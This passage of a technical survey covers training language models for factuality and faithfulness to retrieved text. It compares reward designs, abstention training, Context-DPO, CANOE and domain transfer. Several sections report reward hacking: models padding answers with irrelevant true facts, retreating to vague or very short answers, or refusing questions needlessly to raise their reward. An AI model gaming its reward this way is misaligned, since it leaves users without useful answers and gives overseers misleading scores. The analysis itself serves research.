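An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 30/41, or 0.73, on the first term. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds 0.03, and with μ at 0.1, a win over the original answer adds 0.10, for a total of 0.87.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. A single correct claim scores 0.50 on the first term, and fifty correct claims score 0.98. An answer with no claims scores zero, so this reward does little to train the model to admit ignorance.

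They took the Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on its most precise answers and trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 questions, with four responses to each. The checker read only the final answer, not the chain of thought. The table shows results before any training and after GRPO. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

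| Test set | Kind of prompt | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Questions about specific objects, written by GPT-4 | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | Information-seeking questions | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | Users' factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | Biographies of people on Wikipedia | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
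| Factory-Hard | Difficult prompts that people have checked | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | Difficult prompts from real conversations | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

Precision rose on every set with no loss of detail. But DPO had already reached an average precision of 67.8% from the same starting point. GRPO's advantage was in answer quality, where DPO's win rate was only 37.8%.

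The next table shows how much each term contributed. The figures are averages over the same six sets.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
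| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present the version in the fourth row as their main model, so the main model's reward has no detail term. Adding that term to a reward for precision alone improved both factual scores but made the answers worse, because the model learned to include correct general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term raised the win rate by about 11 points, compared with about 6 from switching from DPO to GRPO with a reward for precision alone.

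Different models checked the answers in training and in evaluation, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned one checker's weaknesses. However, nobody checked the answers by hand.

### Binary RAR: a reward for contradicting nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a much simpler reward, the pass-or-fail contradiction test described earlier, which they call the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They instruct the verifier, Qwen3-32B, that leaving information out is not an error.

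They took their training prompts from real chatbot conversations whose answers contained checkable facts, and dropped any prompt for which they could retrieve fewer than three documents. The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The first three columns are hallucination rates as defined in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025), meaning the share of incorrect claims in long answers and the share of incorrect answers to short questions. PopQA asks about facts of varying popularity, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. AlpacaEval is a length-adjusted win rate for general instructions.

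| Training | Long answers | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA. These figures are percentage-point reductions, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The abstract's 39.3% reduction for long answers is relative.

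On long answers, Binary RAR beat the VeriScore reward by only 3.1 points. Its advantage was clearer on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore reward lowered the model's score by 12.5 points. On Qwen3-4B, the drop was only 3.3 points. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, their VeriScore reward has no relevance term, so the comparison does not test Binary RAR against the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

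The model's biographies became much shorter but kept nearly all their correct claims, while the average number of incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. Its average score across ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and coding, rose slightly from 61.6 to 62.2.

### How a model learns to say "I don't know"

On short questions, most of the improvement came from abstention. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3% before training, and 60.9% of the time on GPQA, up from 49.4%.

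These figures imply that the share of all PopQA questions answered correctly fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. When told to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

The reward alone doesn't explain why the abstentions were so well placed. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it always earns 1, while an answer earns 1 only if it is right. A model could therefore get the maximum reward by refusing every question. Rewarding only correct answers would instead encourage guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know".

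The KL penalty helps explain the selectivity. The target distribution from the first section multiplies the probability of each passing response by exp(1/β). Chen, Asai and colleagues use a β of 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which makes this factor exp(1,000) and leaves failing responses with almost no probability. The passing responses keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the ideal policy is the original model with its failing responses filtered out.

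Suppose the original model says "I don't know" 5% of the time, whatever the question. If 90% of its other answers to a question are right, filtering out the wrong ones raises the share of abstentions to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.855), or 5.5%. If only 1% are right, the share rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0095), or 84%. The filtered model therefore abstains mainly where it would have been wrong, but only if the original model sometimes abstained. Chen, Asai and colleagues likewise rely on Qwen3's existing ability to express uncertainty. Their trained model is still far from the ideal of no wrong answers, since it gets 26.8% of PopQA questions wrong.

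Wang and colleagues omit the KL penalty and build the balance into the reward. On short questions, a correct answer earns 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%. On SimpleQA, one version of this training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.6% to 5.0% and its correct answers from 2.7% to 0.7%. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, while correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%.

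Wang and colleagues also found that their other model, MiMo-7B, became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped steeply within about 40 training steps, while accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose only after the error rate had levelled off. Stopping training early could therefore produce a model that has learned little more than to refuse.

The trained Qwen3-4B also refused some requests for long answers, declining about 30% of biography requests in human evaluation. The share of biographies without an incorrect claim rose from 5.0% to 44.0%, but this measure counts a refusal as correct, so refusals probably account for most of the gain.

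### Short, vague and irrelevant answers

An irrelevant answer can be perfectly accurate, and so can an empty one. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw their model exploit the VeriScore reward in two ways: it added correct but irrelevant facts, and it replaced informative details with broad statements that were almost certain to be true. They tried three variants to find out which features of Binary RAR prevented this:

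- Counting the share of claims that the documents do not contradict, instead of the share they support, led to less relevant statements.
- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5 still made the answers less useful, because the score remained sensitive to style.
- Having the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles that the verifier favoured.

A binary reward alone is therefore not enough. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their result to combining a binary score with a check on the whole response.

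The formula for the target suggests why a pass mark might help. At a β of 0.001, raising a continuous score by 0.01 offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 10, which allows a large change in how the model writes. The model can keep making small gains like this by replacing specific claims with safer ones. Under Binary RAR, a response that already passes gets no extra reward for further changes, so even a weak penalty favours the original style.

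Binary RAR still favours short answers, because they contain fewer claims that could be contradicted. Suppose the original model writes five claims 20% of the time and thirty claims 80% of the time, and each claim has a 5% chance of contradiction. The short answers pass 77% of the time and the long ones 21%. Filtering out the failures raises the share of short answers from 20% to 47%, even with no change in the model's knowledge.

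A poorly restrained model can go further and write only short answers. In this example, that would increase the KL divergence by a further 0.75. The penalty for this is proportional to β. At a β of 0.001 it is 0.00075, so a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the pass rate would outweigh it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different values of β. At 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The researchers do not name the model, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because they used 0.003 for that model in their main experiments. Qwen3-8B did well at 0.001, so the right value may depend on the model.

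A reward can also discourage brevity directly. For long answers, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if every claim is supported and 0 if not, then subtract up to 0.2 for a lack of detail. A minimal answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8, so writing a detailed answer to earn 1 is worthwhile only if its chance of passing exceeds 80%. If each additional claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, that allows only four more claims. Qwen3-4B did learn to say less, going from 8.5 claims per answer to 4.5 on questions about a supplied document.

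### KLCF: a checklist made before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward the model for stating facts it already knows as well as for avoiding errors. Their method, KLCF, does all the retrieval before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The base model writes eight answers to each question.
2. An extractor collects the claims, and a verifier checks each one against ten Wikipedia passages.
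3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims together serve to train a small truthfulness model, which then scores new claims without any documents.

The reward combines three factual scores. Recall is the share of all checklist facts that the response states correctly. Precision is the same share, counted only over the checklist facts the response addresses. Truthfulness is the average score of all the response's claims. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, respectively, worked best. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

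Suppose a response states six of ten checklist facts correctly, gets two wrong and omits two, and its claims receive an average score of 0.70 from the truthfulness model. The factual reward is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.69. A response that states only one checklist fact, correctly, and has a truthfulness score of 0.95 would get 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.75. The checklist therefore reduces the incentive to give short answers but doesn't remove it.

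In practice, recall improved. The table shows results for a 14B reasoning model on LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers based on Wikipedia. Recall is measured against a target of 32 supported claims.

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| GRPO, FActScore | 64.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO, KLCF reward | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| GRPO, KLCF reward | 59.7% | 66.3% |

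This comparison separates the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. GRPO with FActScore gained far more precision than DPO with the same score, but it also lost more recall. Online training is more effective than DPO at optimising what the reward measures, so omissions in the reward do more harm.

The relative weights of the truthfulness score and the checklist affect both precision and recall. When Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model with the truthfulness score alone, its precision on LongWiki rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but its recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With the checklist alone, precision fell slightly to 42.4% and recall rose to 67.8%. The best mixture of the two reached 55.2% precision and 68.1% recall.

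KLCF is also much faster during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, it computed the reward in 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. However, it doesn't check claims outside the checklist against evidence. The truthfulness model scores them using what it learned about the base model's earlier claims, so it can repeat the base model's errors where Wikipedia didn't correct them. The checklist also contains only facts that the base model could already state, so the reward doesn't teach new ones.

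### Rubrics: rewarding what the question asks for

In August 2026, much of the team behind the refusal reward took a different approach to coverage. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric for each question that lists the points a good answer must cover and some optional ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a rubric, and a third model merges the drafts into at most 25 points. Unlike KLCF's checklist, the rubric does not depend on the trained model's existing knowledge.

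The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. Once an answer covers them all, optional points can add up to 0.2. The full reward is

$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{rel}}$$

where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and R_rel is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

For a question with five required and five optional points, a safe answer that covers one required point and loses the comparison earns 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.56. An answer that covers every required point and three optional ones, and wins the comparison, earns 0.97 if every sentence is supported and 0.47 if one is not. One unsupported sentence still lowers the reward by 0.5, but the answer keeps its credit for coverage.

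This also gives GRPO a training signal when all eight responses contain an error, because their coverage usually differs. In such a group, GRPO reinforces greater coverage, whether or not the additions are true.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Grounding is the share of answers in which every factual sentence has support, averaged over four tests. Creative writing is measured by win rate against a fixed model.

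| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding coverage alone cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half, another case of reinforcement learning increasing hallucination. Training with the combined reward improved on the original model in every column, but it raised grounding by only 5.9 points, compared with 19.8 from rewarding grounding alone. On a second model, an 8B Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the combined reward raised grounding from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%.

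The results for grounding alone seem to conflict with those for Binary RAR, another all-or-nothing reward, which left general usefulness almost unchanged. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues require support for every factual sentence, whereas Binary RAR rejects only contradictions. A true detail missing from the documents fails the stricter test, so the model has a stronger incentive to leave details out. The usefulness tests also differed. In early runs with the distilled Llama, answers shrank sharply within a few steps, and the team had to add a penalty for overly short answers.

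These gains mostly come from questions where the model is given a source. On biographies written from memory, no trained version of Qwen3-4B produced a fully supported answer more than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of the people, which this kind of training doesn't expand.

### Marking doubtful steps before answering

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, addresses the same trade-off without reinforcement learning. Its method, calibration-aware generation, lets a reasoning model explore doubtful ideas in its chain of thought, but the model labels each step as reliable or unreliable and builds the answer from the reliable ones.

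To create the training data, the researchers let the model reason and answer as usual, then score each reasoning step with VeriScore. They label steps that score above a threshold "reliable". GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to reproduce both the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. In a second stage for smaller models, a larger trained model supplies its token probabilities for text that the smaller model writes.

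The labels and the revised answers work better together than separately. Averaged over five test sets, Qwen3-14B scored 67.5 on VeriScore F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Training on labelled reasoning with the original answers raised the score to 68.0, training on revised answers without labels raised it to 69.7, and using both raised it to 73.1. Switching unreliable labels to reliable also made the answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

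For Qwen3-8B, the method raised F1 from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 with the second stage. Final answers became 63% shorter, which cut decoding time by 37%. In the same experiments, GRPO scored 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with Binary RAR, so neither reward changed this model's F1 much. On Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised F1 from 61.5 to about 68, compared with 71.8 for calibration-aware generation.

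Binary RAR's flat F1 result on Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original experiments. F1 penalises lost detail, but Chen, Asai and colleagues reported almost no loss of correct claims in biographies. Their average biography had 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 before training and 8.6 out of 13.6 afterwards. With K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, set to 14, these counts give an F1 of about 40 before training, close to the 39.9 in the later test, and 62 after training, compared with 40.1 in the later test. The model trained for the later test probably either kept more errors or lost more correct claims than the one trained in the original experiments. Different training prompts, settings or methods of counting claims could be responsible, and teams often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Until someone repeats the training and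 reports both claim counts, the size of Binary RAR's benefit on long answers remains uncertain.

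## Training a model to follow the retrieved text over its memory

Most rewards in the previous section compare an answer with documents that the model is never given, so it has to answer from memory. In a retrieval system, or when a user asks for a summary, the evidence is already in the prompt. The model then has the narrower task of reporting only what is in the passage.

### What the pairs look like

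A factuality pair ranks two answers by how well they match the facts, whereas a faithfulness pair ranks them by how well they match the passage, so a true answer can rank lower. For example, a pair could use the earlier passage that lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, with the question of how many times Argentina has won.

| Answer | In the passage? | True? | Role in the pair |
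|---|---|---|---|
| Three, in 1978, 1986 and 2022 | Yes | Yes | Preferred |
| Two, in 1978 and 1986 | No, outdated memory | No | Rejected |
| Three, and Messi scored twice in the 2022 final | Only the number | Yes | Rejected |

A factuality score with a detail bonus would rank the third answer first, but a faithfulness pair ranks it lower because the passage does not mention Messi.

If the retrieved passage agrees with the model's memory, the model can answer correctly without reading it, and so learns little from the example about which source to follow. Researchers therefore create conflicts between the two, usually by making the passage false.

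### Context-DPO

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built conflicts between a text and a model's memory from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose facts about popular subjects, which models are likely to remember, and had GPT-4 write a short description containing each fact. Then they replaced the key name throughout the text. The resulting question set, ConFiQA, has 18,000 questions, split equally among one-step questions with one altered fact, multi-step questions with one altered fact, and multi-step questions with every fact altered.

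In one example, the question is who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The altered text states that Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The preferred response uses those two statements to reach the answer Komšić. The rejected response uses the real facts, identifying the country as the United Kingdom and its head of state as Charles III. Both responses come from templates, so they differ in facts but hardly in style. If both begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of the United", the DPO gradients for those shared words cancel exactly, and the training signal starts at "States" or "Kingdom".

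The table shows the percentage of one-step questions for which each model gave the passage's answer. The prompt presents the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to answer accordingly.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt | Fine-tuning on preferred responses | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
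| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses changed almost nothing, so the comparison with a rejected response seems essential. When every fact was altered, Context-DPO raised Qwen2-7B's score from 10.0% to 54.9%.

On altered passages from Natural Questions, the collection that also supplied the training pairs, the trained Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 98.4% of the time, up from 60.7%. Before training, it mentioned the original answer in 69.5% of its responses, which means many contained both answers.

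### CANOE

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. Its method, CANOE, needs only 10,000 synthetic questions with short answers. GPT-4o writes each passage and question from Wikidata facts, so the right answer is known in advance and a program can check the model's answer by string matching. Some passages state the answer plainly, some require several steps, some mix in texts about other subjects, and some are false.

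Rewarding short answers alone taught the model to copy phrases from the passage even when the user wanted a full explanation. Si and colleagues therefore have the model write its reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

1. The short answer matches the known answer.
2. The model can find the known answer when the long answer replaces the passage.
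3. The output follows the required format.

The second score makes the long answer complete, but no part of the reward directly penalises unsupported additions. "Super Mario originated from Japan, where he is a national hero" would pass because a reader can still find "Japan" in it. Even so, CANOE's long answers contained fewer unsupported statements in tests.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o for comparison. The first five rows show the percentage of correct answers. The last three show the percentage of responses in which a verifier found support for every statement.

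| Test | Untrained | Context-DPO | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false passages | 58.2 | 72.9 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| ConFiQA, original passages | 59.3 | 59.5 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| Natural Questions, altered passages | 45.2 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval, false passages | 52.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| Open questions, real retrieval (four sets) | 44.8 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| News summaries | 64.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
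| Text simplification | 77.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Long answers | 58.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE improved the results in every row, including those for three kinds of long text that were not in its training data. Context-DPO improved the results for the two kinds of short question most like those it was trained on. It lowered the score on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, to well below the untrained model's and barely changed the other results.

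Si and colleagues report that CANOE scores 73.6% overall, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. That ranking depends on three tests with false passages, where repeating the falsehood counts as correct. On the other five results, GPT-4o averages 75.3% and CANOE 72.1%.

Estimates of Context-DPO's gain also vary between studies. Bi and colleagues found an average gain of 28 points for Llama-3-8B across the three types of ConFiQA question, while Si and colleagues found a gain of 15 points from a much higher starting score. Bi and colleagues scored more strictly, rejecting any response that also mentioned the original answer, and the two studies probably used different prompts.

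In ablations of CANOE, using plain GRPO on the short answers lowered GPT-4o's rating of the quality of long responses from 79.7 to 23.5 out of 100. Replacing the false passages with true ones lowered scores on both short and long tasks by about five points.

### Summaries

Summaries rarely conflict with the model's memory. Their usual fault is an added or distorted detail, so the training pairs don't need altered facts. Ye and colleagues use DPO to train on pairs of summaries that pass their two-metric agreement filter, described in the section on scoring. To get closely worded pairs, they run beam search, which keeps several probable partial texts at each step, and pair its best summary with its second best or with the one from greedy decoding.

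The next table shows results on one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. AlignScore is a consistency metric that was not used to choose the pairs. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary to the earlier one for overall quality.

| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Preferred after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4B, 2020) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
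| GPT-J (6B, 2021) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

Only the older models made large gains. For the two newer ones, the judge's preference changed more than consistency did. When Ye and colleagues asked the judge for its reasons, it cited extra details in the summaries written before training, which the trained models had learned to leave out. They suspect that the reasoning model gained least because the metrics cover only its final summary, not mistakes in its chain of thought.

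AlignScore and one of the two training metrics both test for entailment, so they may miss the same errors. However, ChatGPT's classification of errors also showed an increase in entirely correct summaries.

Using one metric alone sometimes made the newer models worse, while using both helped every model. Discarding the pairs on which the metrics disagreed helped less consistently. It removed 27% to 37% of pairs and raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings. Similar wording within each pair mattered more. For BART, near-identical pairs gave an AlignScore of 86.6, compared with 72.0 when the best summary was paired with a random sample. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement would suggest the opposite, but they measured similarity in the model's internal states, not in wording.

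### Does better recall weaken faithfulness?

In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that help a model state what it remembers also make it ignore its prompt. They applied several such methods to Llama-2-chat, including DoLa and inference-time intervention, both described earlier, as well as ICD and TruthX. ICD contrasts the model with a version trained to hallucinate, and TruthX shifts the model's internal states in a direction associated with truth.

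To measure faithfulness, they put invented facts in the prompt and asked questions that depend on them. One prompt included the claims that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. They then asked for the official language of the country where the show's creator's spouse is a citizen. Lee's wife was American, so the faithful answer is German. The table shows the 7B model's results in per cent. For the last column, the prompt also contained ten worked examples.

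| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | FActScore | Questions with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 63.8 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 66.5 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Inference-time intervention | 54.7 | 62.4 | 67.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 65.3 | 32.7 |

Every method lost at least 13 points in the last column. TruthX gained the most on TruthfulQA and lost the most on the invented facts, which fits a trade-off between the two aims. Inference-time intervention fits less well, because it lost 14 points without improving either factual score. Part of the damage may therefore be a general loss of the ability to follow a prompt, and some of the failures were answers in the wrong format. The token probabilities are more direct evidence of the trade-off, because each method made words from the prompt's version of a fact less probable and words from memory more probable.

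None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the experiment does not cover the DPO and GRPO training described in earlier sections. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues that training carries the same risk, because fine-tuning mostly on answers the model already knows strengthens its memory and teaches it to neglect the passage. It proposes mixing ConFiQA's altered passages into the training data. Factuality pairs also reward facts the model already knows, so the same argument would apply to them.

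Two later results suggest that a model can learn to follow a passage when there is one and still answer from memory when there isn't. After Context-DPO, none of the four models' TruthfulQA scores moved by more than 2.2 points. Si and colleagues removed the passages from FaithEval's questions and found that CANOE models answered about as accurately from memory as they had before training. Neither result covers the case where the passage is wrong.

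### When the passage is wrong or incomplete

*FaithEval* (Ming et al., 2024) is a benchmark covering three kinds of flawed context. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes it, the benchmark has 4,992 questions, and the expected response is "unknown" when the answer is missing, "conflict" when documents disagree, and the passage's own claim when the passage is false.

The last of these is the only one that rewards a model for repeating an error. GPT-4o answers 96.3% of those questions correctly with no passage, but when given the false passage, it gives the "faithful" answer, the one that matches the passage, only 47.5% of the time. CANOE raises that rate from 52.0% to 74.6% on the same questions, so the trained model follows false passages more often, which is a drawback for an operator whose documents may be wrong.

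*Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal and other specialist work, uses only the missing-answer and conflicting-document questions. One question asks whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the text gives the 2009 figure only for driving alone and the carpooling figure only for 2015. A lawyer would want the model to answer "unknown", and would have little use for a model that scores well at repeating falsehoods.

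A model could still score highly on such questions by saying "unknown" too readily. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks it. They tested 39 models and told each to answer only from the passage or say "I don't know". In 35 of them, answering when the passage lacked the answer was clearly more common than abstaining when the passage contained it. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the questions that lacked evidence, and 57% when it reasoned first. Reasoning made this error more common in ten of the twelve Qwen models tested both ways. Some of the answers given without evidence were correct, so the models were drawing on memory despite the instruction.

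Zhang and colleagues then trained models with GRPO. With evidence in the passage, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. Without evidence, an abstention earns 1 and any answer −1. Suppose the model thinks the evidence is present with probability s and would then answer correctly with probability p. Answering pays better than abstaining when

$$s\,p-(1-s) \;>\; (1-s)-s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s > \frac{2}{3+p}$$

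For p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.53. A model that could not tell the two kinds of passage apart would therefore always answer if three quarters of its training passages contained evidence, and always abstain if only a quarter did. Similarly, in the experiments, more training on answerable questions led to more unsupported answers, and more training on unanswerable ones led to needless abstentions.

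After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on multi-step questions with evidence and one-step questions without it, the model abstained on 62% of one-step questions that had evidence and answered 63% of multi-step questions that didn't. It had learned to respond to the type of question rather than whether evidence was present. Training on each question both with and without evidence brought the error rates below 19% for both question types in both conditions.

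### Setting how far the passage overrides memory

Training fixes one policy for every prompt, but users of the same system may need opposite policies. Someone checking a contract needs its exact terms, even if they look odd. A user asking about a medicine needs a correct answer, even if the model has to contradict the retrieved page.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a decoder with two modes. Truth mode shifts token probabilities towards the model's memory when the passage seems misleading, while strict mode keeps to the passage. The decoder did worse at both tasks without information about which mode was chosen. Truth mode has to estimate which passages are misleading, and a threshold controls how readily it treats a passage that way. Adjusting the threshold to correct more bad passages also makes the decoder depart from good ones more often, which the paper calls a core limitation.

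CAD's α is simpler to adjust because an operator can change it for each request, but it can only add weight to the passage. Mixing the logits of the original model and the faithfulness-trained copy, using Liu and colleagues' method, should allow similar adjustment between the two.

### Training or contrastive decoding

Bi and colleagues compared Context-DPO with prompts and fine-tuning, and Si and colleagues compared CANOE with other trained models, so neither comparison shows how CAD would have performed. The choice between training and CAD depends mostly on the documents and how heavily the model will be used.

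Training suits an organisation that controls its documents and answers enough questions from them to justify the cost. CANOE also improved answers to questions about ordinary passages, where strong contrastive decoding tends to make answers worse. Neither Context-DPO nor CANOE rewards a model for declining to answer, so the training set should include passages that lack the answer, paired with versions that contain it.

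Contrastive decoding is the better choice for a model that the team will soon replace, or when trust in the passages varies from one request to the next. Combining it with faithfulness training is risky, because CAD lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5, which already followed its passages well, as a newly trained model would. Ye and colleagues gained little on summaries with Llama-3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, so a current model may need neither method for that task. If the passages come from the open web, training a model to follow them is hard to justify, since the operator cannot turn that behaviour off for the pages that are wrong.

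## Testing whether the gains carry over to new domains

Most of the gains described so far were measured on test prompts that resemble the training prompts. A model tuned on biographies may be no more accurate on questions about tax law, and a contrast strength that suits encyclopedia questions may worsen answers about a company's contracts. A gain is more likely to carry over to new domains the more the test data differed from the training data.

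### Five kinds of distance

A test can differ from training in five main ways, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest:

1. New entities. The task stays the same and only the names change. Tian and colleagues' 59 held-out biography subjects belong here, so theirs was an in-domain test.
2. New topics. The model answers similar questions about subjects missing from the training data, as in Gu and colleagues' 177 test questions for Mask-DPO.
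3. New answer format. A model trained on long answers has to give a short one, choose an option or dispute the question.
4. New subject field, such as law or medicine. The model often knows less there, and a small slip such as a wrong section number can make an answer useless.
5. New evidence source. Wikipedia covers the field too thinly, so the judge needs statutes or drug labels. This changes how people measure factuality as well as what the model has to do.

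One test can combine several of these changes, and how far it is from the training data depends on the model. Biographies were a new task for Mask-DPO, but the models in *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) were trained on them. That paper seems to be the first to test directly how factuality tuning carries over.

The table shows the share of supported claims or correct answers. Yuan and colleagues' rows are for LLaMA-3-8B trained with DPO. F-DPO is Chaduvula and colleagues' variant of DPO that uses factuality labels.

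| Change from training | Study | Training prompts | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Yuan and colleagues | Biographies | Biographies | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| Topics | Gu and colleagues | General factual questions | Similar questions | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| Topics and task | Yuan and colleagues | Biographies | Open-ended questions | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Topics and task | Gu and colleagues | General factual questions | Biographies | 30.3% | 39.4% |
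| Format | Yuan and colleagues | Biographies | Short factual questions | 74.3% | 70.2% |
| Format | Yuan and colleagues | Biographies | Questions with a false premise | 82.9% | 56.0% |
| Format | Chaduvula and colleagues | Varied preference data | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 50.0% | 58.5% |

Long answers improved even on new topics, but in new formats some results improved and others got worse. Two methods from earlier sections also helped in formats unlike their main training data. Binary RAR, trained on varied chat prompts, reduced errors on short questions, and CANOE, trained on short questions, improved summaries.

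### Training on biographies alone

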